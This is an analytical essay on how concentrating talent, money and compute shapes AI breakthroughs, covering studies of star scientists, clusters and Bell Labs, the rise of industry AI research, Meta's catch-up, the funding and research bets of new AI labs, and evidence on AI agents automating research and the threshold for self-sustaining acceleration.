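A leading scientist can make colleagues more productive and still discourage other people's ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 3,076 small fields of biomedical research after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. They compared each field with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. The fields had followed the same trend until the death, which is good evidence that the death caused the later difference.

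The star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so their decline reduced the field's output by about 2 per cent, while the others' increase raised it by nearly 8 per cent. The measured overall gain of 5.2 per cent is consistent with these figures, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

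The change in the direction of research is clearer than the change in its volume. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, drew on different literature, and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control over grants or journals to keep people out, and outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But newcomers were rarer where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

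Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where a few large teams need expensive and specialised equipment. Dominant researchers might hold back outsiders' ideas more in AI than in biomedicine, or less. Research leaders in a frontier lab decide who gets chips, which gives a dominant figure more direct power than the biologists had. But when that person leaves, outsiders still lack the lab's compute, so their ideas may remain untested.

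### Research clusters

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Enrico Moretti (2021) found that the number and quality of inventors' patents rose when they moved to a larger cluster, meaning a city with more inventors in their field. He followed about 110,000 inventors through US patent records from 1971 to 2007. The ten largest computer-science clusters held 69 per cent of the country's inventors in that field.

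The main worry about this design is that people may move just as their careers are about to improve. Moretti therefore also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline roughly halved the local cluster. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. That supports his explanation, although losing its main employer also harms a city in other ways.

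Larger clusters raised inventors' output modestly on average. The elasticity of an inventor's output with respect to cluster size was about 0.07, so doubling the cluster raised output by about 5 per cent and a tenfold increase raised it by about 17 per cent. Researchers who work near others in their field can exchange practical knowledge, and employers can find specialists more easily.

Contact among researchers in a cluster can also spread a common view of what is worth trying. A cluster can therefore raise output while narrowing the range of work, especially if most people depend on the approval of the same leading figures. Moretti counted patents and their citations, which would show the gain in output but not necessarily the loss of variety.

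Even a small loss of variety could outweigh a gain of this size. Ten independent teams, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, have a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If a larger cluster raises each team's chance to 5.25 per cent, that combined chance rises to 42 per cent. But if one of the ten copies another, only nine independent attempts remain and the combined chance falls to 38 per cent.

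A cluster also differs from a company because it contains many employers. An inventor in Silicon Valley can leave an employer that rejects an idea and take the idea to another. Moretti's result is a reason to expect that AI researchers gain from working in the San Francisco area, where several frontier labs are based, but it gives little support to the view that they would gain from all working for the same lab.

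### Bell Labs and its patents

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, is the usual example of what a rich company can discover. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without charge.

Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied an antitrust settlement that gave other companies free access to Bell's patents. They compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents that the settlement didn't affect. Other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent over the first five years, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. The increase came only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, Bell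 still kept rivals out of the market, so free access to its inventions made no measurable difference.

This is a single case, and patent citations are an imperfect record of who used an idea. The settlement covered inventions that Bell had already made, so the study can't show whether a company would spend as much on research if it expected to give the results away. Bell could also pay for research with money from its telephone monopoly, while frontier labs compete for customers.

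Still, the result fits the history of AI, in which rich companies and universities both supplied ideas that others developed. A concentrated lab can make a major discovery, but the field benefits more if outsiders can use the discovery. In AI, a free licence might not be enough to let them. A small electronics company in 1956 could build products with transistors without owning anything like Bell's laboratories, but a small AI company may not be able to use a method designed for very large training runs.

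### The shift from universities to companies

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. The paper also reports that companies' AI models were on average 29 times as large as universities' in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

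A paper with one company author and nine academics counts towards the 38 per cent, so companies wrote less than that share of the research. Their 96 per cent share of the largest models mainly reflects who could pay to build them, so it reveals less about ideas than the share of papers does. The gap between the two figures suggests that universities kept a much larger part in research than in building the biggest systems, at least until 2020.

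The figure for PhDs doesn't show that universities shrank. If the share of graduates going to industry rises from 21% to 70% while the number of graduates rises from 100 to 300, the number left for other jobs still grows, from 79 to 90. But universities may have lost the people most in demand. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) found that researchers with more highly cited work, and those in deep learning, were more likely to move to companies. Their citations rose at first after a move, but the gain faded over time. This could mean that their work became less influential, or only that their employers let them publish less of it.

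Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024) that after AI professors left for industry, students from the universities they had left founded fewer AI start-ups. A lab that hires a professor gains a researcher immediately, but students lose a teacher, and some of the harm to the field appears years later and elsewhere.

Companies also study a narrower range of methods. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that their variety had stopped growing. Papers with company authors were less varied than academic ones but more influential, and they concentrated on deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and compute. The success of deep learning is a good defence of the labs' record during the age of scaling, but a weaker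 one if scaling stops, because the field would then need the alternatives that fewer people had been working on. The study predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how the later increase in investment has affected the variety of research.

Companies have also become more reluctant to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 and Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are further examples, but individual decisions like these don't show how much useful knowledge the labs withhold in total.

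Secrecy probably hurts universities and small companies more than it hurts rival labs. Rivals released similar models within months of o1, without a paper that explained the method. A frontier lab can hire someone who knows how a rival's system works, or repeat the experiments until it finds out, but a university group usually has to wait for the paper. Three of the eight breakthroughs in the earlier table started in universities, where researchers worked from published ideas. Longer delays in publication would make it harder for such groups to contribute the next one.

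## Meta's hiring drive and the new research labs

Two recent developments come closer to testing what concentrated money and talent can do in AI. Meta tried to buy a leading position by hiring its rivals' researchers. Other well-known researchers left the big labs to found neolabs, companies set up to do research first, usually starting without a product or revenue. Neither is a clean test, because a lot changed at Meta at once and most neolabs are too young to have results.

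### How Meta caught up

Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, lagged behind those of its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, formed a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang, a co-founder of the data supplier Scale AI, joined after a $14 billion deal involving that company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. Zuckerberg then recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, "often personally and at heady costs", according to AFP's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026).

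The exact costs are hard to establish. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in January 2026 reported that chief executives of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts. It didn't name the companies or say how many years the payments would cover. Even so, one such offer is more than Z.ai spent on research and development compute in a year.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the neolab Thinking Machines, joined Meta in October 2025. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for 12 years, left during the overhaul. LeCun doesn't believe language models will lead to human-level AI, so Meta lost a prominent advocate of a different approach while it was trying to catch up in language models.

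The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its AI systems from scratch over nine months. Artificial Analysis, which combines models' scores on a range of tests into one index, gave Muse Spark 52 points, compared with 18 for the best Llama 4 model. Only three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta admitted that Muse Spark was weaker at long tasks and coding.

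Artificial Analysis revises its index periodically, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Muse Spark's score fell from 52 to 43 on the version in use in August, and a later model in the series scored only 36 on a newer version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*. The table therefore compares each Meta model with the leader on the same version. The August scores come from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, and the October scores come from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

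| Index version | Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.0 | 43 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 18 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 10 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |

Muse Spark 1.0 came out before Claude Opus 5, so the gap at release was smaller than 18 points. By October, Muse Wonder Full had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 53. Meta had gone from well behind to second place on this index in about a year and a half.

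### Catching up without a new method

Meta's success is stronger evidence that money can help a company catch up than that it can produce breakthroughs, because a company that is catching up already knows which methods work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai had all moved to less than ten points behind the leader since early June. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, three points more than Meta's best model. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, which would have made catching up cheaper.

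It is also hard to tell how much of Meta's improvement came from the people it hired. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs was already using 84 per cent as much compute as Anthropic in December 2025. Meta then trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. Its deal with Scale AI may have improved its training data. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, partly to pay for infrastructure and concentrate on AI. Compute alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Meta already had plenty of chips when it built Llama 4, but better management of the same researchers might also have helped.

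New recruits also brought knowledge from their old employers. Someone who has spent two years at OpenAI knows which experiments failed there, so Meta can skip them. If most of the benefit came this way, the hiring drive could succeed for Meta without adding to the world's supply of new ideas.

Meta redesigned its model architecture, training procedure and data selection to get more capability from each unit of compute, and Hindustan Times attributes Muse Wonder's advances to features called Active Memory and Active Focus. These could involve new methods, but the scores aren't evidence of that, because rivals reached similar scores with their own methods. So far, Meta's record supports the view that a rich company can get close to the frontier by spending heavily, but it's unclear whether spending can also produce the next breakthrough in methods.

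### How many neolabs there are

Counts of neolabs range from ten to 119. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 labs founded over two years. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts more than 40. Leonis Capital, another investor, counts 119, according to a Chinese version of its report in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The investment fund VC Cafe listed ten, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

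| Count | Labs | Money, $ billion | Average per lab, $ billion | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC Cafe | 10 | 11.6 | 1.2 | Latest large rounds only |
| The Economist | 29 | 23 | 0.8 | Labs founded over two years |
| Radical Ventures | 40+ | 40+ | About 1 | Researcher-led labs aiming at long-term breakthroughs |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | 94.3 | 0.8 | Investment since 2024, including robotics and drug discovery |

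The averages are fairly close, so the totals differ mainly because the lists cover different numbers of companies. Leonis includes Mistral, a French developer with about $400 million in annual recurring revenue, and the robotics company Skild, neither of which is a neolab in the narrow sense. The lists also overlap, so adding their totals would count some companies twice.

Investors have an interest in making the field look large and busy, and Radical Ventures co-led the first funding round of Discovery Loop, one of the best-known neolabs, and has stakes in many others. Of the neolab funding its report counts, $15 billion went to those pursuing general intelligence, while the frontier labs had raised nearly $400 billion. The neolabs most likely to find a successor to today's methods therefore have about 4 per cent as much money as the frontier labs. Even Leonis's broader total for neolabs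 is only about 24 per cent of what the frontier labs had raised.

Fewer than 35 per cent of the labs in The Economist's count had a commercial product, which is reasonable for companies that put research first. Just over half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

### Five research bets

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, has been the most secretive. It had raised $3 billion before the interview with Patel, in which Sutskever said only that he had some promising ideas to investigate. In July 2026 Nvidia announced a "substantial investment" in SSI without giving the amount (Verdict, *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*). Bloomberg reported $5 billion, and an unnamed source confirmed the figure to Reuters (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). That brings SSI's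 total to about $8 billion. Nvidia decided to invest after seeing SSI's unpublished research, which is some evidence that the research is promising. But Nvidia also gains a customer for its chips, which gives it a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder doesn't have.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It is working on world models, which predict the next state of an environment, whereas language models predict the next token. The idea is that a system trained on video and other records of the physical world can learn things that text doesn't contain. Success might not show up on the usual indexes, which test mostly text.

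Flapping Airplanes wants models to learn from far less data. Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded it, and in January 2026 it had 11 employees, one of them still in high school. It prefers to hire newcomers over famous researchers. *Better Wings*, a statement by its investor GV, presents the company as a bet against "scale orthodoxy", the belief that intelligence follows from more compute and data. The company raised $180 million in January and another $1 billion in October, the latter at a valuation TechCrunch put at $6 billion, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*.

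The company's most concrete work so far is a "megakernel", software that lets one program on a graphics chip train a model, run it and do other work at the same time, so the chip is idle less often. If it performs as the company claims, it is a routine efficiency gain. Asher Spector has also talked of models that use data a million times more efficiently, which would be a breakthrough by almost any definition.

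Thinking Machines, founded in February 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has released more than the others. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt existing models. The company has also built Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that uses mixture of experts, a well-known design in which only part of the network runs on each token. Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, thirteenth among about a hundred models, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. So Thinking Machines has shown that it can train a large model, but not that it has a better method.

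Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, and Nvidia later invested an undisclosed amount. Talks on a larger round at a valuation of $50 billion failed in late 2025. In September 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report of talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion. By November, a $5 billion round was nearly complete, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

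Discovery Loop is the newest of the five. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean started it in August 2026 with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. It aims to automate the cycle of proposing hypotheses, running experiments, judging the results and learning from them, starting with machine learning research. On 2 December it announced a first round of $1.2 billion, which Reuters also reported. The company said it had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents improved its models and infrastructure. It also claims each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations Dean knows. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that it published no data to support this. The number of cycles is weak evidence too, since a cycle might produce a useful discovery or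 just a small change of settings.

The five companies have raised about $13.4 billion, excluding the unfinished Thinking Machines round and Nvidia's undisclosed stake. SSI raised 60 per cent of that. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October.

### Can a small lab explore as much as a large one?

Sutskever told Patel that SSI trails the frontier labs by less in research compute than in money. Those labs have to serve users and pay for engineers, salespeople and product features, and they split their research among many projects. SSI can put nearly everything into its ideas and, in Sutskever's view, doesn't need the largest computer to prove them. Patel objected that OpenAI was thought to spend more on experiments in a year than SSI had raised in total.

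Whether Sutskever is right depends on how much OpenAI spends on untried methods, which a rough calculation can illustrate. Suppose SSI spread its first $3 billion over three years and spent 60 per cent of it on compute, or $600 million a year. That share fits Radical Ventures' observation that compute usually takes well over half of a neolab's spending. OpenAI's projected bill for research and development compute in 2025 was about $9 billion. If final training runs took a tenth of that, as in 2024, $8.1 billion was left for everything else. SSI's $600 million would match OpenAI's spending on untried methods if OpenAI used 7.4 per cent of that remainder for them. If OpenAI used half, it would spend nearly seven times as much as SSI.

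A share of 7.4 per cent is defensible for a company improving a method that still works. The argument is much weaker if scaling stops working. OpenAI could then move billions of dollars from routine work to new methods, while SSI has no such reserve. SSI's best opportunity is therefore before the frontier labs start looking seriously for new methods, which gives it a reason to keep its research secret.

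The frontier labs' budgets have also grown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about three quarters as much on compute, excluding the cost of serving users, as SSI has ever raised.

Nvidia's deal will raise SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and that a big computer would make that possible. If SSI's small trials already proved its idea, the deal is what he predicted, and the new chips are for building the product. But if the idea's advantage appears only in large runs, SSI couldn't have known it worked before getting the chips. Outsiders can't tell which is true until SSI publishes results.

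### Where the people and the money are going

Some of the field's research leaders are leaving large labs to start companies. Radical Ventures found that more than 40 neolab founders came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs in its comparison combined. Leonis counts 284 founders at the 119 labs it tracks, and guesses that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run near the frontier. If there are 3,000 such people and every founder is one of them, a little under a tenth have left to start companies. The true share is probably lower, because many founders work on robots or drugs.

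The frontier labs also win people back. Thinking Machines lost two co-founders to OpenAI in January 2026, three months after Tulloch left for Meta. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reports that a third of its team had gone by November, some to Meta. Neolabs are also small. SSI has about 50 people and Discovery Loop has 43, while Anthropic added more than 4,300 employees in 21 months. Leading figures are spreading out, but most staff growth is still at large companies.

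Capital remains much more concentrated, although neolabs are well funded by past standards. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion from OpenAI's founding in 2015 to ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Radical Ventures calculates that neolabs raised about seven times that in a single year. OpenAI developed the first GPT models with far less money, but experiments were cheaper then.

Even well-funded neolabs depend on a few chip suppliers. Nvidia has stakes in 34 of the 119 labs that Leonis counted, more than any venture capital firm. Thinking Machines plans to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems from 2027. Nvidia's chief executive has said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. That is at least ten times what Thinking Machines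 was trying to raise in its funding round, so other companies will have to pay for most of the construction. Alphabet, Google's parent, both invests in Discovery Loop and supplies its cloud computing.

Neolabs choose their ideas more independently, which may be their main contribution. Radical Ventures lists companies working on world models, self-improving systems, learning from simulators, models that keep learning after release, text generation by diffusion, and energy-based models, which score whole solutions instead of producing one token at a time. If 40 neolabs each had an independent 2 per cent chance of finding a successor to today's methods, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 55 per cent. If they were pursuing only six independent ideas, each with the same 2 per cent chance, the chance would be 11 per cent.

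A neolab's discovery might still end up at a frontier lab. In Radical Ventures' central scenario, a larger company absorbs the neolab's people and technology, as Google did with the AlexNet team. A frontier lab would then build the large system using an idea found elsewhere, so the inference about the frontier labs would be only partly right.

### When to judge the neolabs

Funding is a poor early measure of success. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they have revenue, but their investors can follow a drug through clinical trials. Leonis points out that neolabs have no comparable public milestones, so their valuations depend on who founded them, who has joined and how eager other investors are. Discovery Loop sought a valuation of $10 billion and, a few weeks later, $50 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist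 Jeff Dean*. Discovery Loop published no result in those weeks that would explain the increase.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated when each of several neolabs would first have a frontier model. If a lab releases its models, one must rank among the top five on a recognised index. Otherwise, reporting and independent experts must establish that the lab has a model of that class.

| Lab | Median date | Range |
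|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

These forecasts are about reaching the frontier, which a lab could do without a new method, as Meta did. A lab could also find a new method without reaching the frontier, if it left others to build the large model. FutureSearch's dates also assume that scaling will continue. It sees investment in neolabs as a bet that language models will plateau, and it expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has anything serious. If scaling did stop, the frontier would move more slowly and the neolabs would have a better chance of reaching it.

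Past breakthroughs suggest that it will be about 2030 before the neolabs can be judged. Attention, human feedback and diffusion each took between two and seven years to get from first paper to large system, not counting the search for the idea, so a neolab founded in 2025 could easily need five years. An early success would count before then if other labs adopted the method and it still worked in large training runs. One or two failures would mean little, because even investors expect most neolabs to fail. Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital told the Wall Street Journal that the "vast majority" would produce something only incrementally better.

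Histories of past breakthroughs mostly leave out the failures. The counts made in 2026 could allow a fairer verdict, because anyone who keeps the full lists of 29, 40 or 119 companies can compare the number of new methods with the money spent in 2031, including by companies that have since closed. A similar calculation for the frontier labs would require them to disclose their spending on exploration.

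## Experiments with AI systems as researchers

Frontier labs and neolabs compete for the few people who can lead research near the frontier. If AI systems can do that research, a lab can buy more of it by running more copies of a model, so the shortage of people limits it less. By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the coding and experimental work at OpenAI and Anthropic. There is less evidence that they can choose good research directions, which is probably what matters most for breakthroughs.

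### How much work the agents do

OpenAI reported that the share of research compute used by its coding agents rose a hundredfold over six months. The size of that share can't be worked out from the increase alone. It could have grown from 0.1 to 10 per cent, for example.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, the company's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile. A junior research scientist there earns about $350,000. The agents probably cost OpenAI less than it charges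 customers, but it clearly now gets a lot of research work by paying for computing.

An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take an experienced researcher several days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but OpenAI's supply of compute had grown too. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will increase as fast as these numbers.

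Anthropic has a different measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem and decide what to do about it, so leading a task in this sense does not include setting the research agenda.

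Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and OpenAI also produced its own figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators the access they need to monitor such numbers.

METR has already had some of that access. It estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and it thinks AI systems doing research probably caused most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That attribution is hard to check because Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible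 interpretations. The estimate also depends partly on models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

### Choosing what to try

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a test of Claude's judgement. The company took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

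Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had made mistakes in them, which favours Claude. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. At these two rates, Claude would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were detours. The test shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but the decisions were small, such as how to find out why a training run kept crashing, so the test doesn't show that Claude could pick a research programme.

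OpenAI's records are consistent with this. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a very small fraction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing a program, and researchers may prefer to make the decisions themselves.

Agents did much better on a problem with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that reached 70 per cent would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about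 $18,000 of compute.

The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers. But they did not cost much more, since two people with salaries of $350,000 each cost about $13,500 a week. The agents also proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. This is good evidence that a lab can pay for agents to search for solutions to a well-defined problem. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

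Many research questions have no such score, and agents will probably do worse when they can't quickly find out whether an idea has worked. Even the labs' own benchmarks give mixed results. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

Coming up with plausible ideas seems to be the easier part of research. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which research ideas from AI systems got high ratings relative to ideas from people. It also cites a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, who made four attempts at autonomous research and found that the AI systems lacked research taste and skill in execution. Anthropic says its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. If ideas are plentiful and the skill is in picking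 the right one, agents that mainly produce more proposals add little.

Anthropic thinks this may matter less than it seems. It points out that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. That is a reasonable defence of automation while current methods keep improving. Anthropic accepts that if they stop, further progress might require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, and that nobody knows whether today's methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems. The agents are products of those methods, so if scaling stopped producing gains, they might stop improving just when the labs most needed them to find something new.

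### Easy gains first

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a small AI training program without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so a lab should expect a much smaller gain on code that its engineers have already tuned.

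Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) built the apple-picking model of AI research, in which improvements hang at different heights on a tree and AI systems can pick only those below a certain height. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites it as a formal version of the common observation that agents working alone on an algorithm may improve it quickly and then run into diminishing returns.

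Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 possible improvements at each metre of height. People have already picked everything below three metres, and the agents can reach four. The agents soon find the 100 improvements between three and four metres and then run out. Twice as many agents would find the same 100 in half the time. The lab needs a model that can reach five metres to get the next 100 from its agents, while its researchers can spend all their time on the higher branches. In this example, spending on more agents brings a burst of progress, but lasting progress depends on better models or on people.

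Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues at METR have since developed the expenditure horizon, a measure of how well AI systems turn spending into better code, and applied it to NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Such measurements could show how soon extra spending on agents stops helping, at least for problems that a computer can score.

It is less clear how hard the breakthroughs would be for AI agents to find. The transformer was already much better than its predecessor in tiny training runs, so an agent that tried enough designs might have found it by pursuing higher scores. Small runs would give agents no such signal for a method whose advantage appears only in very large ones.

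Even unlimited progress on one part of a system may have little effect on the whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a case in which training has two necessary parts, and the total compute is the sum of what each part uses. If each part uses half the compute and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 per cent of what it was. If that part no longer needs any compute, the total falls to 50 per cent. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's potential speed can at most double in speed. Such gains produce what the paper calls a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also starts to speed up the other parts.

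The paper combines this with a distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. Agents may get much better at work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, but help less with work that is hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. They could then keep improving benchmark scores without finding a method that lets models learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. In that case, algorithmic efficiency might grow faster than ever without bringing the labs closer to a breakthrough. But the two kinds of work can overlap. A system used only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be a breakthrough.

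### The 15 per cent threshold

Better AI systems do more research, which produces better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether this loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

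Suppose each point raises research effort by a little over 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency then roughly doubles research effort. With a return to research of 1, the central estimate from the time series, twice the effort is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time. Above this threshold, each doubling comes faster than the last. Below it, progress slows unless people or chips are added from outside the loop. In general:

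threshold = 1 / (6.5 × return to research)

The 6.5 is the number of points the index gains when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.72.

To estimate how much each point raises productivity, Cunningham and his co-authors compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. To meet the threshold, productivity would have needed to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

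The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about a different model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Research effort also includes experimental compute as well as people's work. If salaries made up a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in people's productivity would raise research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point.

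The loop may be stronger than the 9 per cent average suggests, because the gain from each point has probably been rising. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to four times its original level over the last six, each of the last six raised it by nearly 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also lower when the return to research is higher.

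| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 0.73 | 21% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, even the 9 per cent average would be enough to sustain the loop. If a point is worth only 3 per cent, the loop falls short in every row. The calibration therefore doesn't settle whether acceleration can sustain itself, although on the central numbers it appears not to have done so yet.

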